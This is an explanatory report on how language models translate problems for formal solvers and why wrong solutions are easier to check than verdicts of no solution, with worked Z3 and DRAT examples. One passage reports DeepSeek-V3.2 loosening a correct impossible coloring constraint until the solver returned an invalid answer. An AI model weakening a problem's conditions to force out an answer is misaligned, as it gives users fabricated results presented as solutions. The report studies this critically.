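# Can formal solvers make language-model answers checkable? Wrong solutions and verdicts of no solution

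## What happens when a language model hands a problem to a solver?

A solver is a program that takes a list of formal conditions and searches for values that meet all of them, or establishes that no such values exist. Engineers use solvers to verify chips and software and to schedule jobs. A solver accepts problems only in a formal input language, so users had to learn that language and write the problem in it. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a large language model translates a problem from ordinary language into the solver's input language, the solver works on the translation, and its result becomes the answer.

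Solvers are appealing because their results are correct for the conditions they receive. But a solver cannot check whether those conditions match the problem the user asked about.

### The three steps, and why people split the work

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into problem formulation, symbolic reasoning and result interpretation. The language model first reads the text and writes an *encoding*, which formally states the problem's variables, the values each variable may take, and the constraints on them. The solver then computes a result from the encoding without help from the language model. Finally, the result has to be turned into a reply. For a puzzle about the ages of three vehicles, the solver might output {convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3}, and the reply should say that the convertible is the oldest. Logic-LM used fixed rules for this step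 when the output was simple and a language model when it was not, so a mistake can still occur after the solver has finished.

*SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem-solving into parsing the text, planning a route to the answer, and executing the plan. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model does all three by reasoning step by step in prose. If the model writes a Python program instead, the interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model still has to choose which calculations to do and in what order. With SATLM, the model only parses the text, and the solver does the planning and execution. This matters most for puzzles whose text lists facts without suggesting what order to use them in. When Ye and colleagues had the model work through its own encodings in prose, without a solver, accuracy on word problems involving systems of equations fell from 69.4% to 54.5%.

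A solver can also help with long deductions. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on ProofWriter, a set of machine-generated problems that need proofs of up to five steps. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model did no better than chance once a proof needed two steps or more. When it instead translated each sentence into logic for a theorem prover, the results were nearly perfect at every proof length.

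Those are 2023 models, and a current one hardly needs help with a five-step deduction. The other reason for splitting the work between model and solver holds up better. Ye and colleagues point out that an encoding is closer to the problem description than a chain of reasoning is. A person can check each line of the encoding against a sentence of the description without following the solver's search.

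### Constraints and satisfiability

A *constraint* is a condition that restricts which values the variables may take together, such as "the blue book's position is greater than the yellow book's". A set of constraints is *satisfiable* if at least one assignment of values makes all of them true, and *unsatisfiable* if none does.

The best-known case is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Every variable is either true or false, and the formula combines them with "and", "or" and "not". Every known algorithm for SAT can take exponential time on the worst inputs, though modern solvers can often solve problems with millions of constraints.

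Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, extends this to richer objects such as integers. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines it as checking whether a formula is satisfiable under a background theory that constrains what its symbols mean. With a theory of integers, "+" and "<" have their usual meaning, so the encoding can use them directly.

Another option is answer set programming, which Lifschitz (2008), in *What Is Answer Set Programming?*, describes as declarative programming for difficult search problems. Its programs consist of rules that look like those of the logic language Prolog and are solved with methods drawn from fast SAT solvers.

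### Three speakers in three slots

The example throughout is a small puzzle. Ana, Ben and Cho speak in slots 1 to 3, one per slot. Ana speaks before Ben. Cho speaks immediately after Ana. Who speaks in each slot?

Three people can speak in six orders, few enough to check by hand:

| Order | Ana before Ben? | Cho immediately after Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cho | yes | no |
| **Ana, Cho, Ben** | **yes** | **yes** |
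| Ben, Ana, Cho | no | yes |
| Ben, Cho, Ana | no | no |
| Cho, Ana, Ben | yes | no |
| Cho, Ben, Ana | no | no |

Only Ana 1, Cho 2, Ben 3 fits. Here is an encoding for Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research, in the Python notation that de Moura, in *Z3 API in Python*, teaches:

```python
from z3 import *

ana, ben, cho = Ints('ana ben cho')    # the slot in which each person speaks
s = Solver()
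s.add(1 <= ana, ana <= 3)              # slots run from 1 to 3
s.add(1 <= ben, ben <= 3)
s.add(1 <= cho, cho <= 3)
s.add(Distinct(ana, ben, cho))         # one speaker per slot
s.add(ana < ben)                       # Ana speaks before Ben
s.add(cho == ana + 1)                  # Cho speaks immediately after Ana

print(s.check())                       # sat
print(s.model())                       # ana = 1, cho = 2, ben = 3
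```

Each `add` line only removes possibilities, and the code contains no instructions for finding the answer. The slot limits leave 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, `Distinct` cuts these to the six orders in the table, `ana < ben` leaves three, and the last constraint leaves one.

A *faithful encoding* has exactly the solutions that the problem text allows. If T is the set of solutions the text allows and E is the set of assignments that satisfy the encoding, then the encoding is faithful when E = T. It is *over-constrained* if it excludes a solution in T, and *under-constrained* if it admits an assignment outside T. An encoding can be both at once.

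Faithfulness depends on an encoding's solutions, not its wording, so two faithful encodings can look very different. A SAT version of the puzzle could be faithful even though it would look nothing like the code above. It would use nine true-or-false variables, one for each pairing of a speaker with a slot ("Ana is in slot 1", "Ana is in slot 2" and so on).

To compare E with T, someone has to say how the numbers in E correspond to the people and talks in T. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a formula about a cube and a tetrahedron in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of this kind of translation. Renaming its properties to P₁ and P₂, its relation to R and its two objects to c₁ and c₂ leaves the formula logically identical, but no reader could tell what it is about. In the speaker puzzle, `cho == ana + 1` captures "immediately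 after" only because slot 2 comes later in the day than slot 1. Only the comments in the code specify that order, and Z3 never processes them. Comments do improve the translation, as Ye and colleagues found when they had their model write them in plain language alongside the formulas.

According to the survey, one sentence can also have several acceptable formal versions. "Every student passed some exam" can be encoded as a relation between students and exams, or as a single property, "passed some exam", that a student has or lacks. Either works for that sentence alone, but if the next sentence names a particular exam, the single property can't represent it. So a line of an encoding can look right when compared with its own sentence and still not work for the whole problem.

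### What the solver can return

A run can end in five ways that matter to the user. The small examples below come mostly from Ye and colleagues and from de Moura.

| Result | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | The encoding breaks the grammar of the input language, and the solver never starts | `x == (y + 1` |
| Timeout or unknown | The search ended without settling the matter | 2^x = 3, for a real number x |
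| Unsatisfiable | No assignment meets all the constraints | x = y + 1, y = x + 1 |
| One solution | Exactly one assignment works | x + y = 3, x − y = 1 |
| Several solutions | More than one assignment works | x = y + 1, x > 0 |

Barrett and colleagues specify three responses that a solver can give to a satisfiability check, called *verdicts* here. `sat` means that the solver has found a solution, `unsat` means that it has established there is none, and `unknown` means that the search was inconclusive, whether from lack of time or memory, limits in the solver's methods or some other reason. `unknown` and `unsat` need separate treatment because a solution may still exist when the solver returns `unknown`. For example, 2^x = 3 has a solution at about 1.585, but Z3 returned `unknown` in de Moura's tutorial because the constraint is not a polynomial.

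When a solver returns `sat`, it can also supply the values it found. Logicians call such an assignment a "model", but this report uses *witness* to avoid confusion with language models. When the solver returns `unsat`, there are no values to supply, but the standard allows it to give a proof of unsatisfiability or a subset of the constraints that already conflict.

"Several solutions" is missing from the list of verdicts because a solver normally stops at its first witness. Finding out whether another exists takes a further query. Ye and colleagues built the requirement into their definition of an answer. Let Φ be the constraints, V their variables and Q the quantity the question asks for. A value a counts as the answer only if

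∀V (Φ ⇒ Q = a),

that is, if Q equals a in every assignment that satisfies the constraints. This is a weaker demand than a single witness. Suppose the puzzle's text had left out the sentence about Ana and Ben. Two orders would then fit: Ana, Cho, Ben and Ben, Ana, Cho. "Who speaks second?" would have no determinate answer, while "Does Ana speak before Cho?" would still have one.

None of these results shows whether the translation is correct, so two kinds of failure can occur even when the solver makes no error. In a *satisfiable-but-wrong answer*, the solver returns a witness that satisfies the encoding but violates the problem text or answers its question wrongly. For the three speakers, any order other than Ana, Cho, Ben would be such an answer. In a *no-answer failure*, the problem has a solution but the system returns none, mainly because a wrong encoding is unsatisfiable. A syntax error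 or a timeout can also leave the user without an answer, but these are easier to recognize as failures than an `unsat` verdict, which on the speaker puzzle would look like a valid result.

### The translation as the weak step

The three groups that built the 2023 systems relied on the solver for correct reasoning and saw the translation as the source of errors. Pan and colleagues promised faithful reasoning only if the problem formulation was correct. Ye and colleagues guaranteed the answer "with respect to the parsed specification", meaning the encoding rather than the original text. Olausson and colleagues warned that any information lost in translation could lead the solver to a wrong answer, and they were unsure whether translating was any easier than reasoning in plain language.

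They handled this differently. LINC generated ten translations of each problem, discarded those the prover could not parse, and took the most common answer from the rest. Syntax errors appeared in 13% of GPT-4's translations and 38% of those from StarCoder+, a much smaller open model. The usual cause was a symbol used in two roles, such as "Summer" appearing as a property in one formula and as an object in another.

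Logic-LM tried to repair encodings that failed to run. It sent each one back to the language model with the solver's error message and some worked examples of common errors and their fixes. The model revised the encoding and the solver ran it again, until the errors stopped or the system reached its limit on revisions.

With the repair loop, the share of encodings that ran on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, rose from 66.7% to 84.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 79.9% to 85.8% for GPT-4. Accuracy among the encodings that ran barely changed, going from 61.8% to 64.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 80.4% to 79.9% for GPT-4. More problems reached the solver, and overall performance improved at first. Further rounds of repair kept producing encodings that ran, but accuracy tended to stagnate.

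Pan and colleagues explain that error messages help turn an invalid encoding into a valid one, but a valid encoding can still be wrong. In one of their error cases, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve. The line was grammatical, so it produced no error message. The clearest evidence comes from LogicalDeduction, a set of 300 puzzles that, like the speaker puzzle, are mostly about putting objects in order. Every encoding from both models ran at the first attempt, so the loop had nothing to repair, yet about 12% of the answers were wrong with GPT-4 and 38% with GPT-3.5.

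When an encoding did not run, Logic-LM fell back on chain-of-thought reasoning, so someone who trusts an answer because the system uses a solver may be trusting the language model alone. On a set of law-school admission questions, only 32.6% of GPT-4's encodings ran before repair. Logic-LM scored 43% on that test, with about two thirds of its answers coming from the language model reasoning alone. A user who saw only the final answers could not have told which ones came from the solver.

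The field now has separate names for the two problems. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues divide the checking of translations into *syntactic verification* and *semantic verification*. Syntactic verification checks whether the formula obeys the grammar of the formal language. The most common method is still to feed error messages back to the model, as Logic-LM did. A newer alternative restricts the model at each step of writing to continuations the grammar permits. The survey finds that syntactic checks help across model families.

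Semantic verification checks whether the formula captures what the sentence means, which the survey calls an open challenge. A standard theorem prover can't compare a sentence with a formula because they are different kinds of object. Some methods instead have a language model judge the translation, or take a vote among several models. These methods can address the whole meaning of a sentence, but they offer no formal guarantee and depend heavily on how good the model is. According to the survey, frontier reasoning models with simple prompts now achieve strong results in translation when they are given the vocabulary of symbols in advance.

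Solvers offer some semantic feedback, which the survey describes as rigorous but partial. If the translated sentences should be consistent and the solver returns `unsat`, at least one translation is wrong, and the solver can help narrow down which formulas conflict. The solver gives no such signal when a wrong encoding parses and has a solution.

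## Why is a wrong solution easier to check than a verdict of no solution?

When a wrong encoding has a solution, the solver returns that solution, and anyone who has the original problem can check it against each of the problem's conditions without knowing anything about the encoding or the solver. A verdict of no solution gives the user nothing to compare with the problem text.

### How the encoding's solutions can differ from the text's

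As before, T is the set of solutions that the text allows, and E is the set that the encoding allows. Four kinds of mismatch matter to the user:

| Mismatch | What the solver returns | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| E is empty, T is not | `unsat` | No answer to a solvable problem |
| E is a smaller, non-empty part of T | A witness in T | A valid solution, though perhaps not the best one |
| E reaches outside T, and T is not empty | A witness that may lie in T or outside it | A valid or an invalid solution, depending on which one the solver finds first |
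| T is empty, E is not | A witness outside T | A fabricated solution |

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same cases to analyze solver programs that three language models wrote for 100 combinatorial problems. No program can compute T from a problem text with certainty, so they compare E with the solutions of a curated reference model.

An encoding that excludes some valid solutions does no harm if any solution will do. Mathematicians even over-constrain problems on purpose. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) looks for a way to divide the whole numbers from 1 to n into five classes so that no class contains two different numbers together with their sum. The search added structural restrictions that are not part of the problem, and it found a division of the numbers up to 207. A reader can check it without considering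 those restrictions, by confirming that every number from 1 to 207 appears exactly once in the five lists and that no list contains a forbidden triple. If the solver had returned `unsat`, though, the result would have shown only that no division has that structure.

Excluding valid solutions does matter when the user wants the best one. In one of Wang and colleagues' problems, the goal is to find the cheapest tour on which a traveler can buy a list of goods. The tour may skip cities where the traveler buys nothing, but GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote encodings that required a circuit through every city. If that is the only mistake, any tour the solver returns is still valid, but the cheapest valid tour may have been excluded.

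*From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) gives an example of a fabricated solution. The task was to color four points, each connected to the other three, using three colors so that no two connected points had the same color. This is impossible because the four points need four different colors. DeepSeek-V3.2 first wrote an encoding that was correctly unsatisfiable. When the system reported only that the solver had found no answer, the model weakened the coloring rule, and the solver then returned a coloring in which two connected points had the same color. Anyone who compared that coloring with the problem would have seen the violation.

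### Three mistranslations of the speaker puzzle

In the speaker puzzle, Ana speaks before Ben, Cho speaks immediately after Ana, and the only valid order is Ana, Cho, Ben. Each row below makes one change to the faithful encoding:

| Change | Orders that satisfy the encoding | Comparison with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out `ana < ben` | Ana, Cho, Ben and Ben, Ana, Cho | Ben, Ana, Cho violates "Ana speaks before Ben" |
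| Write `ana == cho + 1` instead of `cho == ana + 1` | Cho, Ana, Ben | Violates "Cho speaks immediately after Ana" |
| Add `ben == 2` | None | Nothing to compare |

With the first clue missing, the solver can return either of two orders. If it returns Ben, Ana, Cho, a single clue is enough to reject it. If it returns Ana, Cho, Ben, the check passes and the answer is correct, even though the encoding is wrong. Checking a witness shows only whether it lies in T, not whether E equals T.

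Reversing the second clue leaves exactly one order, which is wrong. The user can reject it without knowing which line of the code caused the error.

The invented rule that Ben speaks second produces a contradiction. Ana has to speak before Ben, so she gets slot 1. Cho has to speak immediately after Ana, in slot 2, but Ben is already there. Z3 returns `unsat`, which is the right verdict for the constraints it received. If the organizer really had written "Ben speaks second" in the problem, the faithful encoding would be identical to this one, and so would the verdict. Z3's output therefore can't show whether the rule was invented, so somebody has to compare the encoding with the text.

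The user has one other way to refute the verdict, which is to find a single valid order independently. Finding one is easy with three speakers, but people mostly use solvers for problems they can't easily solve themselves.

Checking a witness can also be difficult, because it depends on knowing what the values mean. In a problem about matching pairs for kidney exchanges, Wang and colleagues found that all three language models marked an unmatched pair by listing it as its own successor. The problem description didn't specify a convention, but the checking program required a different one and rejected the answers. An automatic check can therefore reject a solution over its format when a person might have understood it.

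Testing whether E equals T takes much more work than checking a witness because it requires a second formal model to compare with the first. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, do this for optimization problems, where language models often write both a mathematical formulation and a program. Their system uses an SMT solver to check whether the formulation allows any decision that the program excludes, and then the reverse. If both queries return `unsat`, the two models allow the same decisions. The system also has to confirm that at least one decision is possible, since two self-contradictory models would pass both tests.

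Even then, both models can omit the same requirement from the text. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 3,034 problems with models of six sizes. Repair and selection raised the share of outputs in which the mathematics matched the program from 43.2% to 88.2%, but the share that also had a correct answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%. So in about 48% of the final outputs, the mathematics matched the program but the answer was wrong.

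### One example against every candidate

One example proves the existence claim "there is a valid order", but "there is no valid order" is a universal claim, meaning that every possible order breaks some rule. The speaker puzzle has only six orders to rule out. With 20 speakers there would be about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but checking one proposed order would still take a single pass through the list of clues.

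Complexity theory makes this distinction with the classes NP and coNP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Satisfiability of Boolean formulas is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has a certificate of this kind. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to be different. If they are right, no efficiently checkable proof system has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas.

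This applies to the worst cases, but many unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs. For example, the three sentences above prove that the speaker puzzle with the invented clue has no solution. Solvers also derive new constraints that each rule out many candidates at once, rather than checking candidates one at a time, so they can handle problems far too large to enumerate.

Claims that a solution is optimal or unique are universal claims too. Suppose the puzzle's only clue were that Ana speaks before Ben, and the organizer wanted Cho to speak as early as possible. The best order would be Cho, Ana, Ben. If the encoding contained an invented rule that Cho can't go first, the solver would return Ana, Cho, Ben and prove it optimal for the encoding. This order meets every condition in the text, so it passes the witness check, but it is wrong because Cho could speak first.

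To test optimality, Zhang and colleagues ask the solver whether any permitted decision beats the reported value by more than a small tolerance. They treat `unsat` as confirmation of the optimum, but as with any other verdict of no solution, an over-constrained encoding may have excluded the better decision. Testing uniqueness means checking whether a second solution exists, so it also relies on `unsat` for confirmation.

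### What a proof of unsatisfiability contains

With `unsat`, a solver can supply a *certificate of unsatisfiability*, a proof that records its reasoning so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For SAT problems, the standard certificate format is DRAT, short for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology". *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) specifies this format.

SAT solvers work on *clauses*, which are lists of alternatives such as "a, or not b, or c". A DRAT proof is a sequence of lines that each add a clause to the formula or delete one. Every added clause must preserve satisfiability, which means that if the formula had a solution before the addition, it must still have one afterwards. The proof must reach the empty clause, which has no alternatives, so it can never be true. If every earlier step preserved satisfiability, the original formula had no solution.

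A small coloring problem shows how this works. The task is to color the numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no sum a + b = c has all three numbers in the same color, where a and b may be equal. For n = 4 there is a solution: 1 and 4 are red, 2 and 3 are blue. For n = 5 there is none. To encode the problem, let variable 1 be true if the number 1 is red, and so on up to 5. Each sum gives two clauses, which require at least one of its numbers to be red and at least one not to be. The whole proof then has two lines:

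```
-1 0
0
```

The minus sign means "not", and each 0 marks the end of a clause. The first line therefore adds the clause "1 is not red". To test it, the checker assumes the opposite and follows the forced consequences:

1. 1 is red, so 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2.
2. 2 is blue, so 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4.
3. 1 and 4 are red, so 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4.
4. 1 and 4 are red, so 5 must be blue, because 1 + 4 = 5.
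5. 2, 3 and 5 are now all blue, but 2 + 3 = 5.

The assumption led to a contradiction, so the checker accepts the clause. The second line is the empty clause. Since 1 is now blue, the checker follows the same chain with the colors swapped and reaches a contradiction without any further assumption. It therefore accepts the empty clause, which completes the proof.

The checker didn't need to search here, because the proof supplied the useful intermediate fact and the checker only followed forced consequences. DRAT also permits a more general kind of step, in which the new clause doesn't follow from the formula but still can't remove its last solution. A solver can use such a step to fix the color of one number when the colors are interchangeable. Proofs can also delete clauses to make checking faster. Deletions need no check, because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

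Two lines were enough for two colors. With five colors, the largest n for which a coloring exists was an open question for about a century. In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) showed that it is 160, which means that a coloring exists for 160 and none exists for 161. A solver can find a coloring for 160 in less than a minute. The proof for 161 took more than 14 CPU years to compute and fills over two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. Checking it took a little more than 36 CPU years.

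In an earlier case, too, a solution was far easier to check than a proof that none exists. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't. A computer can check the split for 7,824 in a second. The proof for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, and checking it takes about 16,000 CPU hours. The proof was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published 68 gigabytes of compressed data from which others can regenerate it.

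These are extreme cases. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) includes a proof, in a related format, that 273 constraints are unsatisfiable, and it takes up only 359 kilobytes. The paper also explains that people ask for such proofs because solvers are complicated programs and can have bugs. Without a proof, confidence in `unsat` depends on who developed the solver and how thoroughly they tested it. SAT solvers have commonly produced proofs since 2013, and the paper describes DRAT proofs as a requirement in SAT competitions.

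A proof shows that the solver's reasoning was valid in this run, not that the solver is free of bugs. If the solver reaches a correct verdict by a faulty step, the checker still rejects the proof. The checker could also have bugs, but it is small enough for people to verify formally. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) presents a formally verified checker that is almost as fast as the ordinary one, and sometimes faster.

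The same difference shows up when people build solvers. In *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026), a coding agent wrote an SMT solver without any human-written code, and it solved 7,468 benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for Z3. Adding a check for satisfiable results was quite easy. A script inserts the values back into the problem, and another solver confirms them. Proofs for unsatisfiable results were probably the hardest part of the project. The proof assistant Lean accepted 285 of 4,169, and most of the others failed or timed out. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may do better.

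### A valid proof can rest on an invented clue

Proof checking protects the user from mistakes in the solver but not from mistakes in the translation of the problem into a formula, because the checker receives only the formula and the proof, not the problem text.

The speaker puzzle shows that checking a proof can fail to expose an invented clue. In the SAT version, that clue becomes the one-variable clause "Ben is in slot 2". From that clause, the checker can reach a contradiction by following forced consequences. Ana can't be in slot 2 or 3, so she is in slot 1, which puts Cho in slot 2 with Ben. The complete DRAT proof is therefore a single line containing the empty clause. The proof is valid even though the clue about Ben isn't in the text.

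The proof shows that E is empty, but the user wants to know whether T is empty. That follows if T ⊆ E, meaning that the encoding keeps every solution the text allows. This is again a universal claim, and a proof checker can't help with it because one side is in ordinary language. In practice there is slightly less to show, because only the constraints that the proof uses have to follow from the text. This is why unsatisfiable cores are useful for finding the fault.

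Unlike a verdict of no solution, a witness doesn't depend on a correct encoding. If its values satisfy the text, they are a solution. Heule's coloring of the numbers up to 160 would be just as valid if a badly flawed program had produced it.

Mathematicians who use SAT solvers know about this gap and try to keep it small. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a formally verified check of the Pythagorean triples result, which holds "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". Heule and colleagues wrote the program that generates their formula in 19 lines of C, short enough for a person to inspect. For the five-color problem, Heule needed to add clauses that stop the solver from exploring the same coloring under different color names. These clauses are more complicated to generate and could contain errors, so he also proved that adding them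 preserves satisfiability. That proof relates one formula to another, so people still have to check by reading that the first formula matches the mathematical question. The soccer ball paper calls the correctness of this step "impossible to formally guarantee".

This works reasonably well for a famous theorem with a short encoding that many experts can read. It works poorly when a language model writes a new encoding for every request, often for a user who can't read the formal language.

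### Which failure is worse?

A wrong solution is harder to notice than a verdict of no solution, but easier to test. A user who asks for a schedule will notice when none comes back, but can't tell from the verdict whether the translation is wrong or the problem really has no solution. A wrong schedule looks like any other, so the user may never suspect it, though comparing it with the text of the problem would expose the error.

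Optimization researchers mostly worry about silent failures, in which a program runs without an error but solves the wrong problem. *SemOPT* (2026) separates these from crashes and infeasible models, which it groups together because in both cases the failure is "directly exposed by execution or solver feedback". *SAC-Opt* (2025) is also concerned with silent failures. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, calls them "silent formulation failures" and cites a test in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave feasible results but only 0.5% were correct.

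In an example from Wang and colleagues, a text lists nine constraints, but the language model encodes only seven. The solver finds the best solution for those seven and reports it as optimal. A repair loop doesn't catch this kind of failure, just as it didn't catch GPT-4's confusion of "above" and "below" in Logic-LM.

Sarkar takes the opposite view and calls `unsat` "the dangerous outcome" because it is "silent about its cause". A syntax error points to the faulty rule, but an `unsat` verdict looks the same whether the model invented a constraint or faithfully translated an impossible problem. A model that sees only the verdict therefore has no basis for deciding whether to revise its encoding or keep it. In the four-point coloring example, the model revised a correct encoding and replaced a correct verdict with a fabricated solution. Sarkar acknowledges that missing constraints are a problem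 too, since an encoding that wrongly has a solution never triggers the repair loop.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They had language models write programs for scheduling, trip planning and logic puzzles, and allowed up to five revisions whenever a program crashed or found no plan. In a closer analysis of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 on trip and meeting planning, revision largely fixed the "no plan" cases. The wrong plans remained because a program that returned any plan was not revised. Many of the mistakes behind them were trivial, such as encoding a time window as 9 to 16 instead of 9 to 18. Amonkar and colleagues argue that checking whether a plan is correct takes far more resources, and carries more risk, than checking whether a plan exists.

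Much of this disagreement comes from the problems each side studied. Sarkar's 77 test problems included 14 with no solution, so `unsat` was sometimes the correct answer. Amonkar and colleagues treated every "no plan" result as an error to revise, which is sensible only when every problem has a plan. SemOPT groups infeasible results with crashes, which is likewise sensible only when every problem has a solution. "Checking whether a plan exists" here means seeing whether the program returned one, which takes almost no work, while establishing that no plan is possible is much harder.

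Still, to check plans automatically, Amonkar and colleagues first had to write out every constraint of every problem by hand, which took so much work that they sampled only 100 of the 1,000 problems in each domain. A wrong solution is easy to check in that the check is short and doesn't require trusting the encoding. But someone still has to check each answer, and they have little reason to check one that looks fine.

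Which failure is worse therefore depends on what the user already knows. A manager who is sure that a workable roster exists can treat `unsat` as a sign that the translation went wrong, so the greater risk is a roster with an uncovered shift that nobody notices. But a manager who isn't sure may hire extra staff because of a constraint the language model invented, and a formally verified proof of the verdict would only make the mistake look more credible.

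## Does the difference hold when the question is whether a conclusion follows?

So far the user has wanted a solution, such as a schedule or a coloring. Often a user instead wants to know whether a claim follows from a set of statements, for example whether the terms of a contract forbid a sale. FOLIO and ProofWriter, the problem sets used to test the 2023 systems, contain such questions, as does ProverQA, a newer set whose hard problems take six to nine steps of reasoning. The answer is "true" if the claim follows, "false" if its negation follows, and "uncertain" if neither does.

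When the question is whether a conclusion follows, the solver returns `unsat` if it does and `sat` if it doesn't. As before, only `sat` comes with values that anyone can check, so the user gets something to inspect only when the answer is no.

### How a solver shows that a claim follows

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) explains that a claim follows from a set of premises if there is no counterexample, meaning a situation in which the premises are true and the claim is false. A solver can look for a counterexample by adding the negation of the claim to the premises and searching for an assignment that satisfies them all. If it returns `unsat`, there is no counterexample and the claim follows. This method is called proof by refutation. If it returns `sat`, the assignment it found is a counterexample, also called a *countermodel*.

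Take the same three speakers and slots, but with two new premises: Ana speaks before Ben, and Ana speaks before Cho. Two orders fit, Ana, Ben, Cho and Ana, Cho, Ben. With the slot limits and `Distinct` as before, the tests look like this:

```python
s.add(ana < ben)                  # Ana speaks before Ben
s.add(ana < cho)                  # Ana speaks before Cho

s.push()                          # claim: Ana speaks first
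s.add(Not(ana == 1))
print(s.check())                  # unsat, so the claim follows
s.pop()

s.push()                          # claim: Cho speaks second
s.add(Not(cho == 2))
print(s.check())                  # sat, so it does not follow
print(s.model())                  # ana = 1, ben = 2, cho = 3
s.pop()
```

`push` and `pop` add a line temporarily. The order Ana, Ben, Cho is a countermodel to "Cho speaks second", and a reader can confirm that it satisfies both premises.

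The negation is essential. If the program had added `cho == 2` itself, Z3 would also have returned `sat`, which would show only that Cho *could* speak second. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system that tests claims this way may verify only that the claim is compatible with the premises.

### Which wrong answers a reader can catch

Suppose the language model leaves out `ana < cho`. The solver then reports that "Ana speaks first" doesn't follow, and gives the order Cho, Ana, Ben as a countermodel. A reader who compares that order with the text will see that it breaks "Ana speaks before Cho" and know which premise is missing.

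Suppose the model keeps both premises but writes the second as `cho == ana + 1`, which changes "before" to "immediately before". Only the order Ana, Cho, Ben satisfies this encoding, so the solver reports that "Cho speaks second" follows. This is wrong because the order Ana, Ben, Cho also fits the text. An `unsat` result includes no order to inspect, so the reader would have to think of that counterexample unaided.

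With T as the situations that the text allows and E as those that the encoding allows, a "follows" verdict is right for the text whenever T ⊆ E, because a claim that holds throughout E also holds throughout T. Leaving out a premise only makes E larger, so it can never create a false "follows". Inventing or strengthening a premise can. A "does not follow" verdict is right whenever the countermodel lies in T, and a reader can check that for one situation without knowing anything else about E. (Both rules assume that the claim itself has the right translation.)

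In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) describe a wrong verdict of "does not follow" on a FOLIO problem about six types of wild turkey. Tom is a wild turkey and belongs to none of the first five types, so he must belong to the sixth. The encoding included the premise that each of the six types is a wild turkey, but not that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six. Z3 found the claim undetermined because Tom could be a wild turkey of some seventh type. Anyone shown this possibility would probably spot the missing premise at once.

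But the system only converted the verdict to "uncertain" and didn't show the countermodel, so no one could use it. In one run with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, it left 99 FOLIO problems undetermined, of which 37 had a definite answer. Among the hard ProverQA problems, it left 219 undetermined, of which 73 had a definite answer.

Reading a countermodel can also require judging what the text leaves unsaid. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) examines a ProverQA problem about an animal called Forest. One premise concerns "any snake", another calls Forest a "carnivorous snake" in passing, and no sentence states that he is a snake. The expected conclusion follows only after adding the premises that Forest is a snake and that if he is carnivorous, then he is a carnivorous snake. Any countermodel must make at least one of these premises false, and a human reader would reject it as absurd.

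In a FOLIO problem, by contrast, the premises place Beijing in northern China and the claim places it in southern China. The benchmark labels the claim "uncertain" because no premise says that Beijing can't be in both, so an equally absurd countermodel that puts it in both is legitimate. Brunello and colleagues list this dependence on unstated background knowledge as one problem with using such questions to judge translations. A countermodel can show a reader which assumption is at issue, but the reader still has to decide whether the text includes it.

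Some systems don't produce countermodels. Canoğlu and Qara use Prover9, a theorem prover, to look for a proof of the claim and then for a proof of its negation. If it finds neither within a time limit, the answer stays "uncertain", and the user has nothing to inspect.

### Contradictory premises prove everything

The worst case is a set of translated premises that contradict each other. Suppose the language model adds an invented rule, `ben == 1`, to the two premises about Ana. Ben can't speak first if Ana speaks before him, so the premises are unsatisfiable on their own, and they stay unsatisfiable whatever else the program adds. The solver will therefore report that "Ana speaks first" follows, along with "Ana does not speak first" and every claim about Cho.

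Logicians call this explosion. *A Taxonomy of C-systems* describes the resulting theory as trivial, because every formula can be inferred from it. The proofs are valid, and a proof checker would accept them, but they are *vacuous* because they have nothing to do with the claim. A user who wants a schedule will notice if a contradiction in the encoding leaves them without one, but a user who wants to know whether a claim follows will get an unqualified "true" from the same contradiction.

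In Canoğlu and Qara's system, a language model proposes a chain of reasoning and an answer, and Prover9 checks each step separately. If the model's answer is "uncertain", Prover9 tries to settle the question from the premises and the steps that passed. Canoğlu and Qara ran the system with five language models on 817 problems from four sets, including FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProverQA. Prover9 changed 378 answers from "uncertain" to "true" or "false", and 52 of those changes were wrong.

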